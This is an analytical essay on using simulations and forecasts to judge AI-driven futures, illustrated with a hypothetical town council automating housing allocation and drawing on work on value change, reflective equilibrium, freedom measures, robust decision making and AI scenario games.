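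### Forecasts that change the outcome

People can read forecasts and react to them. When a poll predicts the winner of an election, some voters may join the winning side and others may rally to the underdog. In 1954, Herbert Simon, in a paper on elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, argued that a published forecast of human behaviour can still be reliable because the forecaster can allow for the reaction in advance.

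Suppose the council publishes a forecast that a share *p* of households will refuse their first offer. Households that expect many refusals also expect a slow queue, so more of them accept their first offer. The share that actually refuses is 0.7 − 0.4*p*. If the council forecasts 70%, only 42% refuse. If it then forecasts 42%, about 53% refuse. But if it forecasts 50%, exactly 50% refuse, and the forecast comes true.

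A forecast like this exists whenever a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome, and the outcome always stays within the range of possible forecasts. On a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, the outcomes then form an unbroken line from the left edge to the right. That line must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal, at least once.

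Without continuity, there may be no such point. Suppose a published forecast states the risk that a democracy will collapse. Citizens ignore the forecast if the stated risk is below 50%, but organise to defend their democracy if it is 50% or more. The real risk is 70% if they ignore the forecast and 20% if they organise. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high.

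To find the right forecast, the council would also have to know how people would behave without one and how they would react to each possible one. Those reactions would have to stay the same until the outcome was known, and people would have to respond only to the number. If they learned that the council had adjusted its forecast to allow for their reaction, they might react to that too. Trial and error works in the housing example because each correction is smaller than the last. If changing the forecast changed the outcome by a larger amount, each correction would overshoot by more than the one before.

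A situation can also have several possible forecasts, each of which would come true if people believed it. A believable prediction that a bank will fail can make it fail, and a believable prediction that it is safe can save it, so whoever publishes the forecast partly chooses the outcome. If people widely believed that they would never regain control from AI, they might stop trying, which would help make the belief true. A warning can instead prevent the loss it predicts, in which case a very useful forecast would score poorly for accuracy.

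### What might be predictable at long range

Physical and demographic limits are the best candidates for long-range prediction. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4% too high. Assuming no growth would have given a figure about a third too low. Open Philanthropy also warns that many old forecasts are too vague to score or concern things that nobody measures any more, so memorable successes like this one may not be typical. In the town, the number of homes that fall vacant limits how many households any policy can house, whatever people come to feel about AI.

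Broad tendencies are less certain. The proliferation experts knew which countries wanted nuclear weapons and had the means to build them, which was enough to rank the risks 25 years ahead. Similarly, a modeller may be able to say that towns under financial pressure will hand over decisions to AI sooner than others, if AI stays cheaper than staff. But the modeller can't say which town will go first, who its mayor will be or what its residents will think of the change by then.

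We can sometimes predict that an irreversible change will happen without being able to predict when. Suppose a society has a 2% chance each year of taking a step it can never undo. If that risk never falls, the society will almost certainly take the step eventually, but the date is very uncertain. The chance that it has taken the step after *T* years is 1 − 0.98^*T*, which passes one half after 35 years. There is a one in four chance that it happens within about 14 years, and a one in four chance that it takes more than about 69.

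If unfree countries could never become free again, all countries would eventually be unfree, whether they lost their freedom at 2% a year or at 0.2%. The lower rate would only delay it. In the two-grade model of free and unfree countries, by contrast, the long-run share depended on the rates. For the very long run, it therefore matters more whether people can get out of a condition than how quickly they fall into it. Historical data can't settle whether people could get out of a dictatorship that relied on AI. Many dictatorships have ended, partly because they still needed soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to obey, and no past regime shows how long one could last without them.

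## Whose values should judge a simulated future?

Even if a simulation predicted the next thirty years correctly, people would still have to judge whether that future was good. Values may change over those years, so the people who live in that future may judge it differently from those who simulated it.

Suppose the town council is considering an "open homes" policy. Sensors in every flat and access to every household's bank records would let the AI system notice falls, leaks and unpaid rent early, and match families to homes faster. Most residents dislike the idea. In the simulation they complain for a few years, their children grow up with the sensors, and by 2056 hardly anyone misses the privacy. Unlike the residents of 2056, those of 2026 would call this a loss.

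### Present values, future values or both

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew studies the same problem within a single life in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). He describes Aneri, who can train for the police or take a job in conservation. With her present values, she would find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people tend to take on values that fit their jobs, and police work would eventually suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. L. A. Paul calls experiences that change a person's values, such as becoming a parent, "personally transformative".

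Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and the value of an outcome as a weighted average of the values those selves give it. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he explains that the present self decides for the group. It owes something to the later selves who will live with the decision, and perhaps to earlier ones who made sacrifices for it. He adds that societies face the same problem when they shape the far future.

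The town's residents now rate a life with privacy at 7 out of 10 and a life in open homes at 3 (these numbers are invented). Their ratings stay the same if the town keeps privacy, but if it adopts open homes, they come to rate life in open homes at 9.

| Standpoint | Privacy | Open homes |
|---|---|---|
| Present values | 7 | 3 |
| Values of the people living in each future | 7 | 9 |
| Equal weight to both | 7 | 6 |

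If future values have weight *w*, open homes score 3 + 6*w*, which is more than 7 only when *w* is more than two-thirds. Pettigrew's method also allows for uncertainty. If there is an 80% chance that residents stop minding the sensors, and otherwise their score for open homes stays at 3, *w* has to be more than five-sixths. If the chance is two-thirds or less, no weight brings the score for open homes above 7.

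Those figures would be hard to estimate. Paul argues that we can't adequately predict how an experience will change our outlook if we have never had one like it, and no one in the town has lived without privacy. A 9 in 2056 also may not mean the same as a 9 today. And a policy could get a high score by narrowing what people want, as happened when Anna came to want only speed.

Choosing the weights is the bigger difficulty. Burri (2022) points out in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* that, on Pettigrew's theory, rationality requires only that the weights add up to one. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one. For example, Fernando can now commit 10% of his pension to charity, though he knows he will want to keep the money once he retires. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should follow his present values. Burri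 then imagines Fernanda, who would like to spend the money on quirky portraits but will later prefer to give it to charity. The same rule implies that she should buy the portraits, although her later values seem better.

In the town, a rule that favours values close to today's would protect privacy. But under the same rule, a slave-owning society would have discounted the views of descendants who would find slavery abhorrent. To treat the two cases differently, the council must judge which values are better, and it can't derive that judgement from a weighting.

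How residents came to accept the sensors also matters. If they tried living with them and chose to keep them when they were free to go back, their new values deserve some respect. If people who complained lost their place in the housing queue, the later approval counts for much less. A modeller can check how the approval came about because a simulation produces the whole trajectory, but an average of present and future ratings leaves this out.

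### Predicting values or mapping them

The council needs some idea of what future values might be before it can take them into account. In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher (2021) proposes a systematic study of how human values could change. An axiology is an account of what is good and bad, and for whom. Danaher says it can change in three ways: people start or stop counting something as good, widen or narrow the circle of beings who matter, or rank the same things differently.

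The residents of 2056 may no longer value privacy, or they may still value it but rank it below safety. They could answer a question about the sensors the same way in either case. But if they still value privacy, they may want it back once another method can prevent falls.

Danaher thinks values change partly through new ideas and partly through material conditions. He builds on the historian Ian Morris's theory that the way a society obtains energy shapes its values. Foragers had to share what they found and were fairly egalitarian, while farming societies depended on heavy manual labour and came to justify inequality. Danaher suggests that the form of intelligence a society relies on most, whether individual, group or machine, will have a similar influence. On this view, a town that depended on its housing system would come to value whatever helps such systems work, which could include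 openness about personal data.

Other researchers build the interaction between technology and morality into scenarios. Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding (2010), in *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality*, observe that most tools for anticipating a technology's effects concentrate on "hard" impacts, such as those on health and safety, and pay much less attention to "soft" impacts on roles, norms and identities. Even methods that cover soft impacts, they note, tend to overlook changes in morality itself. Their scenario study concerns experiments on human beings in bionanotechnology. A project description from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, says scenarios should include plausible controversies, because too many of them describe societies in which nobody disagrees.

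A technomoral scenario for the town might begin with sensors that save a man who has fallen. A woman then discovers that her violent former husband has seen her data. A court restricts access, and ten years later teenagers find a flat without sensors suspicious. From such a story, the council can see conflicts that a single privacy rating would hide. It can also see why it should plan for values that may change, for example by choosing sensors that residents can remove. Danaher notes that the philosopher Ibo van de Poel has called for designers of technology to allow for such changes.

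Danaher says he aims to map possible values, not to forecast them. Hopster objects that the space of possible values is vast, and proposes studying only the realistic ones. But it is hard to decide what is realistic without judging what is likely. Danaher also claims that promoting certain technologies promotes certain values, which is a conditional projection. A page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good, goes further and describes predicting our successors' moral preferences as essential for setting long-term priorities.

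The council has better reason to trust the map than the predictions, since nobody has a tested method for forecasting values thirty years ahead. It could judge each policy by several plausible sets of future values. A policy that does well under all of them doesn't depend on guessing which set people will hold. Open homes would fail this test if even one set still included a strong wish for privacy.

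### Learning moral change from old texts

Some researchers have tried to find the pattern of moral change in historical data. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry that AI systems trained on present opinions will entrench present moral mistakes. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th to the 21st century and trained language models on each century's texts to stand in for its people. They described each model's values with 19 numbers, based on its answers to questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews.

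They then set three challenges for an AI system that learns from each century in turn:

- Follow: match the values of the current century.
- Predict: come close to the values of later centuries.
- Coevolve: influence the simulated people, who learn from the system's answers, so that they come close to the values of later centuries.

Qiu and colleagues compared systems that learned each century's preferences with systems that extended past trends and learned the forecast preferences. On the prediction challenge, a system that made no forecast scored highest, at 31.7, and the best extrapolating system scored 31.3. With a different training method, extrapolation scored higher, by 29.5 to 23.3. The researchers call these results exploratory and have set up a public leaderboard to attract better methods.

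The simulated people may also be poor stand-ins for real ones. Those from the 13th century are versions of Llama 3, a model already trained on modern text. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent, and that the texts lack cultural diversity. More than 99% of the collection is in English.

The scoring is a deeper problem. Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but they measure progress by closeness to the values of later centuries. If people's values got worse over some period, a system would lose points for resisting the change. By this standard, a system in the town would be making progress if it helped residents stop caring about privacy. A year later, Qiu led *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, which tested whether chatbots reduce the diversity of people's ideas instead of predicting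 moral change. That question is easier to study because a researcher can measure diversity without deciding which values are better.

### Can careful reflection settle the standard?

People might instead arrive at a standard through reflective equilibrium, adjusting their principles and judgements to fit each other, a method that Awad and colleagues want to adapt. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a formal model of this process that a computer can run.

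The model starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic and a record of which sentences follow from which. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and a theory is a consistent set of principles chosen from the list. The model gives every combination of commitments and theory a score:

*Z* = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

Account is how well the theory agrees with the commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles have many consequences. Faithfulness is how far the person has kept the commitments she started with. Each of the three has a weight in the score, and the weights add up to 1. The program finds the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats until neither changes. In 500 runs with random starting commitments, 95% ended with the highest possible score.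 When Beisbart and colleagues varied the weights instead, 88% of runs did.

Such a method could help rule out some measures of freedom. Counting options gets a low score for account, because it implies that Ben's four buses make him freer than Anna, which most people reject. But it is also very simple, so it could still get the highest overall score if systematicity had enough weight.

The case of Ruth and Tom is harder. A councillor may feel that Tom is as free as Ruth, because the operator always gives him the district he wants, and also that a right of appeal would make Tom freer. The first judgement fits a measure of the options people actually get, and the second a measure of domination. Beisbart and colleagues tested a case in which five starting commitments equally supported two incompatible principles. The program kept three of the commitments, dropped one and reversed another. The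 rival principle would have scored just as well, and the program chose between them at random.

The result also depends on where people start. Someone from 2026 and someone from 2056 would begin with different judgements about sensors, and each could reach an equilibrium that the other rejects. Giving more weight to faithfulness would keep each closer to their own starting point. Even people living at the same time may not agree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated communities in which every member was certain to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to settle on just a few equilibria.

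The council could still use the method to show people what they would have to accept under each measure. Anyone who counts options has to accept the verdict about the buses, and anyone who looks only at the options people actually get has to accept that Tom's right of appeal adds nothing. People may still disagree about which of these conclusions to accept.

### Is freedom a neutral standard?

Using freedom as the standard would not avoid the dispute over values. The council could keep people's options open so that the residents of 2056 can decide about privacy for themselves, but it would still have to decide which options count.

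Suppose one policy leads to a town where homes are private and each household has a legal right to choose among three districts. The other leads to a town where homes are open to the system. The system has so much data on who wants to move that it can offer each household six districts, but the operator may withdraw any five without giving a reason.

| Measure | Private town | Open homes |
|---|---|---|
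| Number of districts | 3 | 6 |
| Empowerment, if the operator behaves as usual | 1.58 bits | 2.58 bits |
| Empowerment, if the operator does its worst | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |

Open homes rank above the private town by the first two measures and below it by the third. The result of a measure based on possible preferences depends on whose preferences it includes. If it includes today's wish to live unobserved, the private town is better for some preferences and open homes are better for others, so neither ranks higher. If it includes only the preferences of the residents of 2056, who have no such wish, open homes do at least as well for every preference.

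Theories of freedom also disagree about which interference reduces freedom. Danaher describes a classification by Christian List and Laura Valentini in which some theories count all interference and others count only unjustified interference. If a fair vote made the sensors legitimate, they might reduce freedom under the first kind of theory but not under the second.

One person's options can also reduce another's. Suppose ten households each have a different reliability score as tenants, from 1 (least reliable) to 10, that only they know. Each can show a landlord its records or keep them private, and the landlord assumes that every silent household has the silent group's average score. At first the average is 5.5, so households 6 to 10 gain by showing their records. The remaining five average 3, so households 4 and 5 show theirs, followed by household 3 and then household 2. Only household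 1 stays silent, and the landlord can infer its score from its silence.

Economists call this unravelling. Every household still has the right to keep its records private, but that right has become worthless because the others have disclosed theirs. The council could protect privacy by forbidding landlords to use the records, but reliable households would then lose the chance to prove themselves. Anyone who builds a model that adds up everyone's freedom has to decide how to weigh such losses and gains, as Heitzig and Potham do when they choose how strongly their metric should penalize inequality.

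Even the importance of individual choice is disputed. Danaher cites work by Owen Flanagan, who found that Buddhist communities usually deny or play down the value of the individual self, while Western liberal communities embrace it. Danaher also points out that an open future would not be valuable if every option in it involved immense suffering. Scoring a simulation only by the number or range of people's options therefore favours one view of what matters, and may leave out suffering, which nearly everyone cares about.

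It is easier to defend the weaker claim that people with very different values have reason to want a way to correct their mistakes. The residents of 2056 could keep the sensors and still want the power to remove them. But to keep that power, the town would have to maintain staff and procedures that work without sensors, and a generation that doesn't miss privacy may not vote to pay for them.

### Who should run the simulation?

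A model that predicts how people will respond to a policy also helps its owner find a policy that gets the response the owner wants. In the town, 40% of simulated residents might accept the sensors when the council's letter says "monitoring", and 65% when it says "home care". If the sensors come automatically unless a household objects, 80% might keep them. Even if the council ran the simulation to learn what residents think, it would also learn which wording and default make them more likely to consent.

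Steering requires less accuracy than forecasting. Park's best-informed agents exaggerated the experiments' effects but ranked them well, and a council needs only the ranking to pick the most persuasive letter.

The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports that the cognitive scientist Włodzisław Duch called simulated personas like those of MatrAIx another step towards the complete manipulation of people. The word "complete" goes well beyond the evidence, since nobody has shown that these personas respond as real people do. The newspaper's concern about unequal information is more convincing. A company could test thousands of approaches on simulated tenants, while the real tenants would see only the one that worked best.

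A simulation can also produce a terrible recommendation that nobody intended. The Prindle Institute's *Computer Simulations and the Ethics of Predicting Human Behavior* reports that Wesley Wildman, a director of the Modeling Religion Project, was troubled when one of his models implied that the best way to deal with extremist groups was to assassinate their charismatic leaders. Another model suggested that an ecological disaster would reduce secularisation. Similarly, a model that scored only freedom could give its highest score to a plan in which the council deceives residents now, because this would leave them with more options in 2056.

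Shults and Wildman, in *Ethics, Computer Simulation, and the Future of Humanity* (2019), discuss the professional code of ethics that many modelling societies have adopted, and add their own framework for people who simulate human behaviour. They describe it as a toolkit for making ethical decisions, not a set of guidelines. They also ask whether people should model the origin and destiny of humanity even if they can. A toolkit can help a conscientious modeller, but it does not protect residents from one who ignores it.

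One possible protection is to make models public. Wildman and a colleague argue that others will do this work in secret anyway, so it is better to do it openly and speak out about the dangers. The Prindle Institute replies that "someone else will do it" doesn't remove a person's responsibility, and doubts that openness would prevent much harm. Openness would let residents know that the council had tested twenty letters and sent the most persuasive one, so they could allow for that when they read it. But a landlord could use the same published model. The council might therefore publish its questions, assumptions and results, while restricting access to agents built from interviews with residents.

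Rival models would make it harder for the council to hide a convenient assumption. A tenants' association might build a model in which the operator abuses its power, or in which people keep wanting privacy. Building one requires money and access to data, which the council may have to provide. If both sides use the same language model to simulate the residents, their models may share its errors.

Residents could choose the criteria before anyone sees the results, so that the council can't pick whichever measure favours its plan. Danaher recommends that groups studying future values first generate ideas, then discuss them, and then agree on a joint result. A residents' panel could work the same way, which would prevent officials from controlling the agenda by drafting the list of criteria. If the panel couldn't agree on one measure, it could ask for results on several. Later residents would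 need the right to choose again, because otherwise the 2026 panel would be deciding for people who had no part in it.

Even with these safeguards, the council could use an accurate public model to manipulate people, so it would also need limits on use. The rules could allow the council to compare policies but forbid it from testing persuasive messages or making predictions about named individuals, and an independent auditor could inspect a log of every simulation. The boundary between comparing policies and testing persuasion isn't sharp, because a default setting is both part of a policy and a way to influence people. In doubtful cases, the auditor could consider whether a measure would still work if residents knew how it was expected to influence them. A shorter waiting list would still attract people who knew that the council had predicted their reaction, but a letter that works only because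 it obscures what the sensors do would lose its effect.

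## How do simulations fit with scenario planning and macrostrategy?

The council can use a simulation of 2056 to look for weak points in its plans, even though it may not believe the simulation, given the record of long-range forecasts. To show that a plan could fail, a modeller only has to find plausible assumptions under which it does, and doesn't need to know which assumptions are true, as a forecaster would. Planners worked this way with written stories long before they used computers.

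### Scenario planning at Shell

Scenario planners write several contrasting accounts of the future and test a plan against each. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, 2024) credit Herman Kahn of RAND with pioneering the method in the 1960s. They say its most famous use was perhaps at Royal Dutch Shell, around the 1973 oil crisis.

Pierre Wack led scenario planning at Shell. His first scenarios combined obvious uncertainties, and managers found little use for them. He then separated what was still uncertain from what was almost certain to happen. Some oil-exporting countries were earning more than they could spend and so had good reason to leave oil in the ground. Oil would stay cheap and plentiful only if several unlikely things happened together, which Wack called miracles. A manager who accepted this could prepare for a price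 rise without knowing when it would come.

According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Shell handled the crisis significantly better than others in the industry. But this was one company in one crisis, and the best-known account is Wack's own. Companies whose scenarios misled them have less reason to write about the experience.

Planners often build scenarios by listing the forces that could affect a plan, picking the two that are most important and most uncertain, and writing a story for each combination of outcomes. The council might pick whether the town can afford housing officers and whether the AI system's operator stays trustworthy. That gives four stories, few enough to discuss in an evening. In one, the operator abuses its power and the town can't afford to staff the appeals panel.

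A plan can do well in every scenario considered and still be fragile. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, showed this by simulating simplified versions of three well-known scenarios for the world's environment and economy. They tested a policy that would reduce pollution per unit of output by an extra percentage point a year. It did well in all three scenarios, even the one called "Barbarization", but it could fail catastrophically when they made small changes to the assumptions behind Barbarization.

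### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues developed their method, robust decision making, for conditions of deep uncertainty. These are situations in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value them. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes the aim as better decisions, not better predictions. The method works roughly as follows:

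1. List the available policies, the uncertain facts, the possible rules by which the system changes, and the standards for judging results.
2. Run each policy through hundreds to millions of combinations of facts and rules. Each combination is one possible future.
3. Calculate each policy's regret in each future, which is the gap between its score and the best score that any listed policy gets in that future.
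4. Take a policy with low regret in most futures, search for futures where its regret is high, and find out what they have in common.
5. Revise the policy to deal with those futures, and repeat.
6. When no further revision helps, work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify a different choice.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method with a simple model of a rich North and a poor South over the twenty-first century. They began with 16 policies, each speeding up pollution cuts by a fixed amount. All 16 failed badly in many futures on at least one of four measures of human welfare, because mild policies did too little in some futures and strong ones cost too much in others.

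They then tried a target called "No Increase", under which governments would do whatever was needed to stop pollution per unit of output from rising. A computer search found a future in which cleaner production in the South cost about ten times as much as past experience suggested, and meeting the target ruined the South's economy. The next version, "Safety Valve", kept the target but relaxed it whenever the annual cost passed 1% of output.

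Safety Valve had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures. In the worst of them, pollution set off repeated epidemics. Lempert and colleagues calculated that a policymaker should prefer the best alternative only if each of those 51 futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. That would give the 51 a combined probability of about 19%, compared with 2% if all futures were equally likely. People who disagree about hundreds of details can still discuss whether those 51 futures are that likely.

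A group of RAND experts then suggested surprises that might defeat the Safety Valve policy, such as a future generation that lives in a virtual world and cares about nothing familiar to us. Simulating that generation had little effect on the policy's regret, but the modellers changed only how the generation made decisions and still judged the results by the original four measures.

### Three policies for the town

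Suppose the town is choosing among three policies:

- Full automation: AI allocates every home, and the officers leave.
- Officers only: the town uses no AI.
- AI with a reserve: AI allocates most homes, while a small team of officers decides one case in five and hears appeals.

The council considers three futures. In "Steady", which it thinks has a 60% chance, the AI works well and its operator behaves. In "Abuse" (25%), the operator favours applicants who never complain. In "Squeeze" (15%), the town loses much of its income. A residents' panel gives each result a freedom score from 0 to 10, based on households' choice of homes, their right of appeal and the town's ability to change course. All these numbers are invented. The table shows regret in brackets.

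| Policy | Steady | Abuse | Squeeze | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 9 (0) | 2 (5) | 6 (0) | 5 |
| Officers only | 4 (5) | 7 (0) | 2 (4) | 5 |
| AI with a reserve | 7 (2) | 6 (1) | 4 (2) | 2 |

Full automation is best in the most likely future and has the highest average score, 6.8, compared with 6.3 for AI with a reserve. But it could leave the town 5 points worse off than the best option for the future that occurs, while AI with a reserve would leave it at most 2 points worse off.

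To compare the average scores of full automation and the reserve, the council only needs to agree on the probability of Abuse. Full automation beats the reserve by 2 points in both Steady and Squeeze and loses to it by 4 in Abuse. If Abuse has probability *p*, full automation has the higher average when 2(1 − *p*) is more than 4*p*, or when *p* is less than one-third. Councillors who think Abuse is less likely than that may still prefer the reserve as insurance.

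They could also improve it. Suppose the town starts with a smaller reserve and expands it if appeals overturn more than one refusal in twenty. If this version scored 8, 6 and 5, its largest regret would be 1. The plan works only if the town can still recruit and train officers at that point, which a modeller can check with the viability kernel.

### What the method takes from its modeller

Adding a policy that nobody would pick can change which policy is recommended. Suppose someone adds a merger with neighbouring towns' housing services to the three policies in the table. It scores 10 in Squeeze, when the neighbours are also short of money and open their homes to everyone, but only 2 in Steady and 0 in Abuse. Its largest regret is 7, so nobody would pick it. But the best score in Squeeze is now 10 instead of 6, which raises the reserve's regret there to 6. Full automation's largest regret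 is still 5, so it becomes the recommended policy.

The list of futures also matters, though its effect depends on the decision rule. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) compares minimising the largest regret with the max-min rule, which picks the policy with the best worst score, and finds max-min often too conservative. Suppose the council adds a future in which the national government takes over all housing, where the officers-only policy scores 1 and the other two score 0. Under max-min, the council would now choose officers only because it scores one point more in that future, even though it loses 5 points in the most likely one. If the council minimised the largest regret, it would still choose the reserve.

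But regret can be low even in a disaster, if no policy prevents it. After the national takeover, no policy has a regret of more than 1, though households have lost nearly all their choice, so the council should look at the scores as well as the regrets. In Safety Valve's worst future, even the best policy also ended badly. Lempert and colleagues took this as a reason to look for other policies, such as better public health, which their model was too simple to include.

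The method also can't determine how to measure freedom. If the panel had counted only the districts listed on the application form, and the abusive operator left the form unchanged, full automation would score 9 in Abuse as well and so have no regret in any of the three futures.

Running a model thousands of times doesn't correct a mistake in its rules. One remedy is to include futures generated by rival models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across several model structures, without assigning the structures probabilities, and looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. According to its title, this approach favours faster cuts in emissions. The council could likewise include one model in which the system houses a fixed share of the waiting list and another in which the number of vacant homes limits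 how many people it can house.

There seems to be little work of this kind on AI. The LessWrong post *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai* reports finding many forecasts of AI timelines and catastrophes but no computational exploration of this type, although software for it exists. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends robust decision making to governments that must choose which emergency capabilities to pay for. It suggests favouring capabilities that are useful in many futures or protect cheaply against the worst ones.

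### Role-play exercises

People who study AI futures have more often used games. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies racing to develop powerful AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected the impressions of the game's three senior facilitators, who had overseen 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

The facilitators saw some patterns again and again. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Players usually formed national blocs, and a bloc losing the race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players stole AI models or technical secrets in nearly every game. Good outcomes almost always depended on cooperation, which usually came only when governments imposed it.

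A game like this can reveal moves its designers hadn't considered, because the players are trying to win. But how often an event happens in the games doesn't show how likely it is in the world, because the designers decided what each move could achieve and the players weren't presidents or chief executives. The facilitators found that even Americans had trouble switching quickly between playing presidents from different parties. The patterns also come from three people's memories of games they ran themselves.

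In their conclusions, freedom mainly means the autonomy of states. The facilitators came to see agreements that guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to success. Such an agreement might prevent a war, but it could also protect a government that uses AI to control its citizens. The agreement might rank much lower in a model that scored it for personal freedom.

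RAND runs shorter exercises about crises caused by advanced AI. Rich Girven reports 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios, with the goal of preparing for crises rather than predicting them. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. Since many groups face the same crisis, researchers could give half of them an emergency plan and compare the groups' decisions. This would test whether the plan helps people in a game, but not whether it would work in a real pandemic.

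### Scenarios from language models and expert panels

In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) used GPT-4 to write short stories set in the United States in 2029 about harm from AI in the news media. They then gave GPT-4 the text of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires transparency about AI-generated content, and had it rewrite each story as if the law were in force. They kept 117 pairs of stories, and 234 Americans rated them.

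The law lowered the average severity of the harm by 0.38 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and by 0.72 points in stories about loss of autonomy. In one of these stories, a reader named Mary can't escape partisan news until labels on AI-written articles prompt her to look for other views. The raters scored the severity of her situation at 4.67 without the law and 2.67 with it.

But GPT-4 wrote that Mary would notice the labels and act on them. A real reader might ignore them, and the raters had no way to check. The study therefore measures how people react to GPT-4's account of the law, not the law's effect. The result for autonomy also rests on only six pairs of stories. GPT-4 failed to produce suitable stories for 11 of the 50 types of harm requested, including discrimination and AI systems acting on their own. A council that used this method might never see a story about the dangers that the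 model writes about badly.

Planners can also consult experts through a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. This limits the influence of the most senior or talkative person, but the experts may still converge on a shared mistake. *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Costa and Aparicio, 2025) cites a study that used a Delphi process to build scenarios for AI. The paper reports a figure from that study of 40–50% for unemployment caused by AI by 2040, but it is unclear from the wording whether this is the unemployment rate or the probability of such unemployment.

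Costa and Aparicio built their own scenarios from published research. A program sorted the articles into six topics, and the researchers chose three that they judged both important and uncertain: education, renewable energy and finance. They then described four futures, from "Optimistic Future" to "Economic Downturn", and drew curves for economic growth, social well-being and technology.

The equations determine most of what these curves show. Apart from random variation, each curve rises towards a ceiling, so the economic index goes up even in the downturn scenario. More AI education or renewable energy is meant to raise the ceiling. The equations don't include finance or freedom.

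*Cognitive Scaffolds for a Human Future* (Pabo, 2025) uses the term "agent-based model" for a list of 34 groups, such as investors and parents, whose reactions the reader thinks through without a computer. The list could help the council notice people it had forgotten. But nobody can reliably work out by hand what happens when 34 groups keep reacting to one another.

### Macrostrategy and crucial considerations

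The council is choosing one policy for one town, while macrostrategy is the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-run prospects and what we should therefore prioritize. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an idea or fact a "crucial consideration" if taking it into account would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts.

One of Bostrom's own arguments, from 2003, is an example. It argues that someone who has been trying to speed up technology should try to make it safer instead. If humanity could one day fill the reachable universe with happy lives, every year of delay would waste an enormous amount of value, which makes faster technology seem urgent. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would lose only a small share of that value, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point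 would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Searching for futures in which a policy fails can reveal crucial considerations within a model. In the town, a probability of Abuse above one-third reverses the ranking by average score. But the search covers only what the modeller included. A program that varied the speed of technological progress but never allowed for extinction would not have produced Bostrom's argument.

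A broad survey can help a modeller decide what to include in a simulation. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) identifies five areas in which AI could affect people for many generations: science, cooperation and conflict, power and inequality, how people gather information and solve problems, and the values that steer the future. Clarke and Whittlestone look for effects that make the world permanently better or worse, lock in important features of it, or change the risk of global catastrophe or extinction.

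They find ways AI could both help and do harm in every area. Faster science could eliminate diseases or make dangerous pathogens easier to create. They also describe how competition can override a society's values. Japan largely eliminated firearms technology and kept a samurai-led order for over 200 years, until the threat from Western powers after 1853 forced it to rearm. The town could lose its housing officers to the same kind of pressure.

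### Keeping options open

When people don't know which future would be best, they can avoid decisions that they can't reverse. Economists call the benefit of keeping choices open "option value". Suppose there is a 60% chance that the town's AI system will prove reliable. Dismissing the officers brings a benefit of 10 if it does and a loss of 10 if it doesn't, so dismissing them now is worth 2 on average. If the town instead keeps them for another year at a cost of 1, learns whether the system is reliable, and dismisses them only if it is, the average value is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, which is 3 more than acting now. If the town would learn nothing during the year, waiting would only add the cost of 1.

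The philosopher William MacAskill has applied similar thinking to the whole of civilisation. In a 2025 essay on persistent path dependence, he argues that events in our lifetimes could have effects that never fade, partly because AI could enforce an institution's rules indefinitely. He has also introduced the term "viatopia" for a society that is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if its members haven't agreed on what a perfect society looks like. Such a society would have a low risk of catastrophe and allow different moral views to develop.

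A modeller could look for viatopia by listing several rival ideals and finding the states from which a society could still reach any of them. This goes beyond the viability kernel, since a society might stay within acceptable limits forever and never reach anything better. But a society that could reach a good future may still be unlikely to. If one company could block every path to that future, the modeller would also have to explain why the company wouldn't do so.

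It also matters whose options remain open. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should avoid strategic disaster on the way to advanced AI and maximise decision-makers' long-term options. But a government can increase its own options by monitoring everyone, which reduces those of its citizens.

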